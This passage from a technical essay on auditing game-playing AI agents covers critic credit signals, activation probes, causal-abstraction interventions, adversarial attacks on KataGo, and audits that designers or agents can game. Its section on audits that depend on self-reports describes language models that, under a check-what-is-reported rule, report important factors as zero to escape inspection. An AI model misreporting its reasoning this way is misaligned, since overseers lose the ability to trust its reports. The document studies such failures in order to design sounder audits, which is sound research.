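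The critic's inputs can also affect which actions get credit. *CaPtain* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models that write code, gives an example from recorded attempts at physical tasks. When the critic also received the language model's internal activity, 35% of the total absolute advantage moved onto the robot's requests to look at its surroundings. The attempts were the same, so the shift came from the critic.

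In the same study, counts of the robot's earlier actions helped the critic predict success. Before the robot had grasped an object, the critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one from the same starting point 86% of the time, up from 77% without the counts. But the counts also partly indicated how much time had passed, and the critic got worse at identifying which actions had helped. It began to assign negative credit to looking around.

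The gate value is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear what trains the gate. The value may stay near its initial 0.5, and the gate would then look active even if the agent had never learned when to trust the factors.

Even with a gate of 0.5, the factors can supply more than half of the training signal. In the attack example, the ordinary advantage was −0.10 and the factored sum was 0.374, so the factors supplied 79% of the combined magnitude.

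### Controls for the critic's readings

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report no test in which they changed a factor and observed the policy, so their readings cannot replace the intervention tests described earlier. Additional controls would show how much of each reading comes from the way the program computes it, and whether the rest is related to the agent's play.

Random play is the easiest baseline because the benchmark already includes a random player, though it scores that player only on win rate. An auditor could train a fresh set of factor outputs on the random player's games, with the same losses, and record calibration, sign agreement and credit share. A random player ignores every factor, so any calibration would not reflect strategy. But random games have unusual boards and lengths, so a closer match would be an agent whose critic can see life totals but whose policy cannot. Even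 then, the policy might infer something about life totals from the damage spells in the graveyard.

The auditor could also add a meaningless seventh factor, such as the coin-toss counter. It should not be an input to the policy, and its weight in the blend should be zero so that it doesn't influence training. Under the assumptions above, its calibration would be about 0.33. A better imitation of the life buffer would copy the sequence of life changes from an unrelated game, which keeps their usual sizes and timing. If the copied factor scores as well as the real one, the real one's calibration is no evidence of strategic knowledge.

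If a correlation disappears when the factor labels are shuffled, that does not by itself show that the critic's readings describe the policy. Suppose an auditor compares the life advantage with the predicted change in board pressure after training. The correlation would drop even for a random player, because the life advantage contains the change in life and not the change in board pressure.

The auditor should instead shuffle the labels before training, so that the calibration loss pairs each output with the wrong prediction, such as the life output with the prediction for board pressure. The auditor then trains several agents with correct labels and several with shuffled ones, and measures how they respond to edited life totals and boards. If the two groups respond alike, the comparison gives no evidence that matching each output to the right prediction helped shape the policy. Each training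 run counts as one observation.

The remaining control is to replay a position with a different action. The auditor restores a saved position, makes the agent attack in one set of games and hold back in another, and lets the same frozen policy play on. The difference in average factor return between the two sets is the effect of attacking on that factor when this policy plays the rest of the game. The auditor can then check whether the advantages logged during training predict these differences.

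Suppose attacking improves the final life buffer by 2 points on average, and the final buffer has a standard deviation of 10. With 200 games for each action, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, so the effect would be just large enough to detect. At 100 decisions per game, the 400 games for one position would take about ten minutes at the benchmark's reported speed.

### Credit and replay in ALFWorld

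In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) compared credit signals with replay in ALFWorld, a text environment where an agent succeeds or fails at household tasks. The agents were language models, and the signals credited individual turns instead of strategic variables. One signal came from a judge, a language model that read the record and scored each turn 1, 0 or −1. The other, implicit credit, came from the probabilities that the agent's own model assigned to its actions when given the task's outcome.

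Zhang chose 172 turns from 43 recorded attempts. At each turn, the program restored the situation, took either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the agent continue 16 times for each action. Repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds gave 27,520 continuations in total. The measure of an action's effect was

$$\text{replay contrast}=\text{success rate after the original action}-\text{average success rate after the four alternatives}.$$

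The two sets of replays gave fairly similar values (correlation 0.736) but ranked the turns quite differently (rank correlation 0.330). A few large contrasts may have produced most of the agreement in values. Even with 80 continuations per turn, an exact interval excluded zero for only three of the 172 contrasts in the second set. Replay is therefore a noisy standard, and a credit signal that differs from it isn't necessarily wrong.

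To compare the signals with replay, Zhang used a larger set of turns with three continuations for each action. The judge's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the replay contrasts, which was statistically significant but small. The figure for implicit credit was 0.019, indistinguishable from zero. When Zhang compared each signal with a shuffled copy of its own scores, neither was detectably better than the copy. (These results do not establish that the judge is better than implicit credit, because the intervals are wide and the study did not test that difference.)

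Implicit credit did track the agent's confidence, with a median rank correlation of 0.75 between the credit and the probability the agent gave to its action. An earlier version of the paper describes an agent that tried to take the same cloth four times in a row, with a confidence above 0.9999 at three of the turns in that attempt. A signal that follows confidence can therefore give high credit to an agent stuck in a loop.

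Another test used the scores to choose where to intervene in 30 failed attempts. At the turns with the lowest implicit credit, replacing the agent's action with the best alternative from the first set of replays raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points in the second set. This is weak evidence for the signal, because the gain was only 3.3 points larger than from applying the same procedure at a random turn, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Picking the turn where the agent was least confident gave the same average gains.

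ALFWorld differs too much from Magic for these figures to apply to CGFA-PPO. They still show why an auditor should compare a credit signal with chance and check whether a simpler quantity explains the signal's apparent success.

Even perfect agreement with replay would validate only the credit, since replay measures what an action does, not why the agent chose it. To connect the readings with the policy, an auditor could train ten agents separately, log the calibration and credit share of life for each, and measure how much each agent's attack probability falls when its life total drops from 18 to 3. If either reading predicted the size of this fall in new agents, designers could use it as a quick way to decide which agents to test first. With ten agents, the correlation between a reading and the fall in attack probability would have to be at least 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

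## Looking for the variables inside the network

Suppose an agent passes the test on the danger of dying because its attack probability falls by more than 0.4 when its life total drops from 18 to 3. Its network may be comparing the agent's life total with the damage the opponent can deal next turn, or it may be treating any total below 5 as dangerous. An agent using either rule would pass, because the test used only positions where the opponent could deal at least 3 damage. At 8 life against creatures that can deal 10, an agent with the damage rule holds back, while one with the fixed cutoff attacks and may die.

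An auditor who suspected a fixed cutoff could check for it by editing more positions. Looking inside the network can lead the auditor to suspect one, because it may reveal which quantity the network computes when choosing a move. It can also distinguish policies that make the same moves for different reasons. Delfosse and colleagues could read their Pong agent's rule from its decision tree, but an auditor of an ordinary network has only its activations to work from, the numbers its internal units produce in a given position.

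### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

A probe is a small model that predicts a variable from a network's activations. The auditor runs the network on many positions, records one layer's activations and the variable's true value for each, and trains the probe on these pairs. The probe's accuracy on new positions indicates how much information about the variable that layer contains.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each, then splits into a policy and a critic. McGrath and colleagues took many of their variables from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written scoring formula, and added 116 of their own, such as whether the board contains a fork or a pin.

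For a numerical variable, they fitted a weighted sum of activations on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They then scored the probe on 30,000 other positions:

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m(c_m-\bar c)^2},$$

where c_m is the true value in position m, ĉ_m the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training, but exceeded 0.75 at the tenth layer from 64,000 training steps onward.

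McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's raw input, to find out what its layers had added, and on random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit arbitrary data. The comparison with the input would matter a great deal in Magic, because a probe can compute the life buffer directly from the input if both life totals are included. Whether the opponent can kill the agent next turn is a better target, because the network has to combine several inputs to compute it.

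In all 12 cases where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White's position, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately. The probe apparently measured a quantity close but not identical to Stockfish's score.

A probe can find only variables that someone has thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people had not named, then tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. A strong Magic agent might likewise use a strategically sound variable that is missing from the auditor's causal model.

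### Why a successful probe is not enough

McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe measures correlation and cannot distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it. For example, suppose one unit in Player B's network records whether the board is strong and no unit records life. Board and life match in 80% of positions in the invented card game, so a probe can predict life with 80% accuracy from the board unit alone. If the auditor tests the probe on positions where all four combinations of board and life are equally common, its accuracy drops to 50%.

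Even a probe that passes this stricter test does not show that the policy uses the variable. B's life total might enter the network and remain in a unit that has no influence on the move. The probe would then be right every time, and B would still ignore its life total. In AlphaZero, the policy and the critic share all 20 layers, so the network may compute a concept only because the critic needs it. (AlphaZero also runs a search before it moves, so the network's move probabilities do not determine its play by themselves.)

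Probe scores can also be nearly the same when performance differs widely. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of a learned model that a program uses to plan its actions in a control task. In the four versions that worked properly, probes for the state of the task had an r² of 0.89 or 0.90, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a more direct example, from language models that learned a board game with X and O pieces by reinforcement learning. Probes could still decode whose turn it was after training. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for X's turns and O's turns, and added multiples of it to the activations at six layers as the model chose a move. They concluded that the pattern in the middle layers did not by itself drive the move.

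### Changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probes with changes to the activations to test whether an agent had learned to plan, even though it had no built-in model of the game with which to look ahead. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

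The network has three main layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues probed for two variables on each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never. The true values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

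Their probes, trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000, did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent were using the time to improve a plan.

The researchers then tried to change the plan. For each value k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k, and computes a score w_k · g from a square's activations g. Adding the weights to the activations raises that score:

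$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=w_k\cdot g+\lVert w_k\rVert^2 .$$

Evidence that an edit has given the agent a new plan must come from what the agent does next, because the probe's score for k on the edited square rises whether or not the agent uses the variable.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. In some levels the choice was about the agent's own path, and in others it was about the path of a box. An intervention had two parts:

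1. At every step, add the weights for "never" to squares on the short route.
2. Add the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent steps or pushes that way.

An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with weights of similar size from untrained probes. They ran five versions of each.

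| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights are an important control because they diverted the agent in about 30% of cases in five of the six comparisons. Their success rate also varied between versions, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. When the target was the agent's path, the trained probes did much better than the random weights at every layer. For boxes, the evidence is strongest at the third layer and weakest at the first. The 200 levels of each kind came from 25 designs that the researchers rotated and reflected, so they carry less information than 200 separate designs would.

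The results show that the edited activations influence the route, but it is less clear what they represent. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the weights for "never" may partly represent "wall". Adding them to the short route could make the agent act as though the route were blocked. An auditor could check this by probing for walls after the edit, or by editing with the direction weights alone.

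*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. The network stores future moves in particular groups of activations and extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values in these groups. These values spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can develop. Marking a square as blocked may therefore be part of how such a network revises a plan, which would make "wall" and "never" hard to separate.

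Three papers from 2026 build on this work. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* applies the same method, probing and then intervening, to networks that plan routes. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* examines how many layers a Sokoban agent needs if it can carry its computation over from one step to the next. The best such agent had four layers and earned more reward than the best agent without carry-over, which had eight. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* turns the findings of Bush and colleagues into a checklist for judging AI research agents.

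A network can also compute something useful and then not use it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network that fails to solve some puzzles, and attributes this to learned preferences that override its look-ahead. An auditor who found only the look-ahead would have expected better moves.

### Copying a variable from one position to another

Adding a list of weights can produce activations that no real position would cause, and the auditor may then learn little from the network's behaviour. An interchange intervention reduces this risk by copying activations from another position. The auditor runs the network on a source position and saves the activations that are supposed to carry a variable. The auditor then runs the network on a base position, replaces the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and lets the network finish choosing its move.

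The causal model predicts the result. If X is the variable and H the activations that are supposed to carry it, the network and the model match on a pair of positions when

$$\text{Network}\big(\text{base};\,H\leftarrow H(\text{source})\big)=\text{Model}\big(\text{base};\,X\leftarrow X(\text{source})\big).$$

If this holds for every pair, the model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it is a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changing its variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same equation to train networks to acquire the structure of a chosen causal model.

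For example, suppose that in the invented card game a player takes one action per turn and the opponent has one creature of power 5. The player is in danger if the creature's power is at least the player's life total. A good player attacks when it is not in danger. When it is in danger, it casts a removal spell if it has one and otherwise holds its own creature back to block.

Let d be 1 if there is danger and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if the player holds a removal spell and 0 if not. The network's middle layer has two units, with activations h₁ = d − r and h₂ = d + r.

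| | d | r | (h₁, h₂) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 18 life, removal in hand | 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | Attack |
| Source: 3 life, no removal | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | Hold back |
| Base with the source's danger | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | Cast removal |

The causal model predicts that copying danger from the source into the base will make the player cast its removal spell. Copying only h₁ changes the activations to (1, 1) and the player holds back, while copying only h₂ changes nothing and the player attacks. Danger is spread over both units, so the auditor has to compute it as (h₁ + h₂)/2, replace the base's value with the source's, leave (h₂ − h₁)/2 unchanged, and convert the result back to h₁ and h₂. The player then casts removal. Neither original position produced that move, so the result can't be due to copying the source's whole decision.

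Apart from scale, this change of coordinates is a 45-degree rotation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, a method that finds such directions automatically. The method adjusts the mapping between activations and variables until the network's outputs after each swap match the causal model's. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree.

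The auditor should include pairs for which the causal model predicts no change. Suppose the source player has 3 life but the opposing creature has power 2, so the player's life is low but they are not in danger. Copying the activations for danger into the base game should leave the base player attacking. If the base player casts removal instead, the copied activations may represent "life below 5", the proxy from the beginning of this section.

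*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural causal model first determines whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in separate sets of units, but they found them after rotating the activations.

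Geiger and colleagues also set out three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. The last condition helps diagnose mistakes. If an agent attacks when it should hold back, its danger variable may have the wrong value, or the value may be right but the rest of the network may not use it. The auditor can copy in the correct value and see whether the move improves.

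### When any mapping is allowed

The rotation in the card example was simple, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that performs a task correctly can be matched to any causal model that solves the task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations.

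The reason is that a sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the entire position from the activations. It can work out what the causal model would do after the swap and supply whatever activations lead the network to that move. The match is perfect, but the mapping has done the causal model's work. (The proof also requires that inputs can be listed one by one, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network has room for the model's variables in the right order.)

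Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice, even with networks that cannot do the task. On the pair-comparison task, which has only two answers, a complicated mapping reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights. They also tested language models that had to name the person receiving an object in a short story. With a complicated mapping, the match was close to perfect even for untrained models, whereas a linear mapping, which can only form weighted sums of activations, came close only once a model was fully trained.

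An auditor who allowed any mapping might "find" a life-based danger variable in player B's network if B's life total left some trace in its activations. The result would reflect the search for a mapping more than how B plays.

### Simpler mappings and new positions

One reply is to make the permitted mappings part of the claim. Geiger and colleagues hold that a network implements a causal model only relative to a suitable class of mappings. Restricting the class to rotations or other linear mappings is partly justified because later layers can easily use information in this form. But a network may store a variable in a more complicated way, and Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that do so when repeating sequences. Failing to find a linear mapping is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent.

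A linear mapping can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a search can create a false variable by joining two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output. They found such variables in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

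Player B shows how this happens. Let one unit, u, be +3 at high life and −3 at low life, and have no effect on anything else. Let a second unit, v, be +1 when the board is strong and −1 when it is weak. B attacks whenever v is positive. The auditor takes a base with high life and a source with low life, both with a strong board:

$$\text{base }(u,v)=(3,1),\qquad \text{source }(u,v)=(-3,1).$$

Now suppose the search returns the 45-degree direction, u + v, which is 4 in the base and −2 in the source. Replacing the base's value with the source's, while leaving u − v unchanged, gives (u, v) = (0, −2). Since v is now negative, B holds back, so copying "life" has changed B's move even though B never uses its life total.

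In this case the auditor can catch the error by editing the game. Changing B's life total from high to low changes u but not v, and B keeps attacking. If copying activations has an effect that the corresponding change in the game does not, the mapping may have created a new pathway. This comparison is less helpful if the agent does respond to its life total in the game, because the response may still run through a different part of the network from the one the auditor found.

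Testing the mapping on new positions gives further protection. Sutter and colleagues fitted their complicated mapping for the language models on one set of names and tested it on another, and the interchange accuracy was low. Test sentences that reused the names from fitting had not exposed the problem. In Magic, positions from the same games and decks would be a similarly easy test. The auditor should fit the mapping on some decks and test it on others, and should hold out unusual combinations for testing, such as a strong board with a low life total.

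*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the intended information without damaging the rest, and compares its edits with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. An auditor can test the search in the same way by repeating it on an untrained copy of the network, and again with a deliberately wrong causal model, such as one in which the artwork on the lands determines whether to attack. If these searches score as well as the original search on new positions, the original score is not evidence that the policy computes danger.

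## What a passed audit leaves open

An agent can pass all the tests in the previous sections and still have serious faults. The auditor chose which variables to change and in which positions, and the agent's designer may have known what the tests would be.

### Variables missing from the model

The turn number is not among the 13 variables in the Magic model. It shouldn't affect a player's moves, because the same position calls for the same play on turn 5 and turn 12. But opponents usually have more creatures later in the game, so an agent that receives the turn number as an input could learn to treat a high turn number as a sign of danger.

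Two hypothetical players, C and D, face a set of positions in which a good player attacks at 18 life and holds back at 3. Half the positions come from early turns and half from late ones.

| Probability of attacking | Player C, any turn | Player D, early | Player D, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 18 life | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| At 3 life | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Response | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.40 |

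D has the same averages as C at both life totals. In every position, C and D both meet the prediction registered earlier, a fall of at least 0.4 to 0.1 or less. If they respond alike to the other listed variables, the audit will give the same results for both. Yet D passes up half of its good attacks late in the game and only a tenth of them early on, and only the turn number accounts for the difference.

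The auditor can expose D by changing only the turn number in a position. Testing an irrelevant feature like this one doesn't require a causal model, because the expected response is always zero. The Amidar agent failed such a test when changes to the displayed score ruined its play. HackAtari includes a test of this kind for Space Invaders that moves the protective shields one or three pixels to the right. Blüml and colleagues say people often don't notice the change.

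An audit can miss features the auditor didn't think to test, so it helps to choose some at random, such as from the 3,077 numbers that the Magic network receives. If changing 300 randomly chosen inputs one at a time has no noticeable effect on the policy, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the inputs have a noticeable effect when changed alone. But about 30 inputs could still have one, and the turn number, if it is a single input, had only a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the network is small, the auditor could test every input, but a shortcut may depend on two inputs together, and 3,077 inputs form 4.7 million pairs.

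A response to a randomly chosen input is not necessarily a fault. The Magic model also omits the number of cards in the opponent's hand, which a good player considers. The auditor therefore has to check in the simulator whether changing the input changes the best move.

### Failures outside the sampled positions

Suppose an agent makes a terrible mistake in one ordinary position out of 100,000. A random sample of 200 ordinary positions has a 0.2% chance of including one where it makes the mistake. If the agent handles all 200 correctly, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 1.5% of ordinary positions. An opponent who knows how to bring about the mistake could still cause it in nearly every game.

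This happened in Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, another program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights.

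The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

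KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. The retrained network won all 50 games against the original adversary in one test, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo against it. The second was a new Go program built around a transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo uses.

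The table gives the adversaries' win rates. Visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

| Defending program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
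| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.) The adversaries differ from row to row, so the table does not show whether KataGo became safer or weaker between 2023 and 2024. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show whether later releases still have the weakness.

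An auditor can run the same kind of attack by training an adversary against the frozen agent. Wang and colleagues needed about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. At that rate, attacking a Magic agent trained for a million steps would take about 35 minutes, though the proportion may be very different in another game. An adversary could also beat a mediocre Magic agent just by playing better. To rule this out, the auditor can check whether the adversary loses to weak players, as the Go adversary does.

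A failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where its training stalled. The adversary from the ninth round won 42% of its games against the same network at 65,536 visits. An auditor who tested only the new adversary might have wrongly concluded that more search removes the weakness.

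Some searches for failures take less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, without training an adversary, looks for game settings in which an agent fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that generate moves in board games. One of its attacks picks the legal move that makes a probe's reading of the board least accurate. An auditor could similarly search for positions where the policy's measured response differs most from the expected one.

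Once a search has found a failure, the auditor can study it by returning to paired positions. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. KataGo's activations were similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few groups of units at layer 26. Training on ring positions had changed the same units.

### Training on the audit

Each Go defence worked fairly well against the attacks it had trained on, and an audit can lead to the same narrow success. Suppose player B's designer learns that B failed because it attacked at 3 life, and adds the auditor's edited positions to B's training. B may learn only the fixed cutoff described earlier, holding back whenever its life total is below 5, and it will then pass a repeat of the audit.

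Blüml and colleagues warn that HackAtari could lose its diagnostic value if it becomes popular and agents overfit to its variations. They also believe that an agent trained only on the original game is probably pursuing the intended goal if it copes with enough variations. This inference depends on the agent not having trained on the variations.

Designers can weaken an audit even without training on it. Suppose a faulty agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A designer who submits 20 such agents has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, if their results are independent. The calibration loss in CGFA-PPO raises a related problem, because it trains the critic to improve one of the readings an auditor would use to judge it.

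The best protection is to keep some tests private and replace them once a designer has seen the results. New tests should differ in kind as well as in detail. For player B, for example, the auditor could vary the damage the opposing creatures can deal as well as B's life total. The auditor should also ask how many agents the designer trained and how they chose which one to submit.

### Audits that depend on the agent's own report

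Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied how the choice of what to check can reward an agent for hiding something. They tested five commercial language models on 200 problems from each of four sets, covering social bias, arithmetic and two kinds of question answering. Each model answered a problem and then rated the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. In a question about hiring, the factors might include the candidates' identities and qualifications.

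The auditor replaces a factor three times and counts how often the answer changes. Let Δ be the true probability that replacing the factor changes the answer, p the importance that the model reported, and n the number of replacements. If the auditor checks this factor, the model's average penalty is

$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}.$$

The second term comes from the auditor's measurement error and applies even when the model's report is correct. With Δ = 0.5 and n = 3, the average penalty is 0.083 for an honest report and 0.333 for a report of zero. Reporting honestly is therefore the model's best strategy if it cannot influence which factors the auditor checks.

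Checking every factor takes a lot of work, so an auditor may prefer to concentrate on those with high reported importance. If the chance of a check is proportional to reported importance, a factor reported as zero is never checked and brings no penalty. Zhang and colleagues computed which reports would give an imaginary agent the best score, using influences measured in 4,000 combinations of model and problem.

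| How the auditor chooses factors | Important factor reported as zero | Unimportant factor exaggerated | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| The same, with a bonus for each reported factor checked | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
| Independently of the report | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Based on the figures, 63.1% of the factors appear to have had no influence, and the agent seems to have hidden all the others under the proportional rule. Some of these cases may have been ties. If replacing a factor always changes the answer, there is no measurement error and no penalty for an honest report.

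Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for checks that do not depend on the report. Reserving 10% made about 98% of the imaginary agent's reports honest, but 10% will not always be enough. If a problem has five factors, one with an influence of 0.5 and four with none, their formula implies that honesty beats reporting all zeros only when the reserved share exceeds 62.5%. Using 30 replacements per factor instead of three reduces the measurement error, and about 14% is then enough.

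When the researchers listed the expected reward for each option, the real language models nearly always chose the report with the highest one. Without the list, they chose the honest report much less often, even when it had the highest expected reward. The experiment therefore shows that the models follow stated incentives, but it is weaker evidence that they would discover those incentives unaided.

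The agents in the Magic benchmark do not write reports, but an auditor could create a similar gap by using the critic's credit shares to decide which factors to test. A factor with a low share would go untested, even if the policy relied on it heavily. The auditor should therefore choose some factors without regard to their credit shares.

The designer shouldn't decide how to group the variables either. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors in the social bias questions into two, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794, even though the models' answers and reports had not changed.

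### When behaviour reveals a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that seems to make good behaviour under enough interventions proof of a correct causal model. The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. The agent's regret is the average payoff of the best policy minus the average payoff of its own. If regret is low under a rich enough set of interventions, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximately correct causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

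A bet on the invented card game shows how choices can reveal a causal quantity. A spectator who accepts the bet gains 1 if the player wins and loses 1 if the player loses. The organisers announce that they will award the player the win outright with probability r. Otherwise they will give the player a weak board and let the game run. If x is the player's chance of winning with a weak board, a perfect spectator starts accepting the bet when

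$$r+(1-r)x=\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\tfrac12-r}{1-r}.$$

If the spectator switches at r = 0.265, then x is 0.32, the win rate that the causal model gave for a weak board. We learn this number from the spectator's choices alone. A spectator with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch anywhere between r = 0.25 and r = 0.28, which puts x between 0.31 and 0.33. Richens and Everitt use the same idea in their proof, where they look for mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

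The theorem's conditions are much stronger than anything an audit can check. The agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it cannot see. An intervention can set a variable to a constant or shift its value, but cannot depend on other variables. The theorem also allows for exceptions in finely tuned environments, for example where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average.

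The theorem as proved covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, so it applies to the spectator but not to the player, whose moves change the game. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), appears from its title to extend the theorem in this way.

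An audit with only a few interventions leaves many causal models possible. Suppose the auditor tests the spectator once with a strong board and once with a weak one, and the spectator accepts the first bet and declines the second. Both choices are right, because the player wins 78% of games with the strong board and 32% with the weak one. But a spectator who put the chances at 51% and 49%, or at 99% and 1%, would make the same choices. The auditor also learns nothing about the effect of life from either choice.

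Tests are more informative near the point where the best decision changes. If the spectator declines at r = 0.2 and accepts at r = 0.3, and both choices reflect its estimate of x, that estimate must lie between about 0.29 and 0.38. For a Magic agent facing creatures that can deal 5 damage, the auditor should compare 5 life with 6 as well as 3 with 18. The auditor can then change the damage to 8 and check whether the agent switches decisions at a higher life total. An agent that has learned a fixed cutoff will still switch at the same total.
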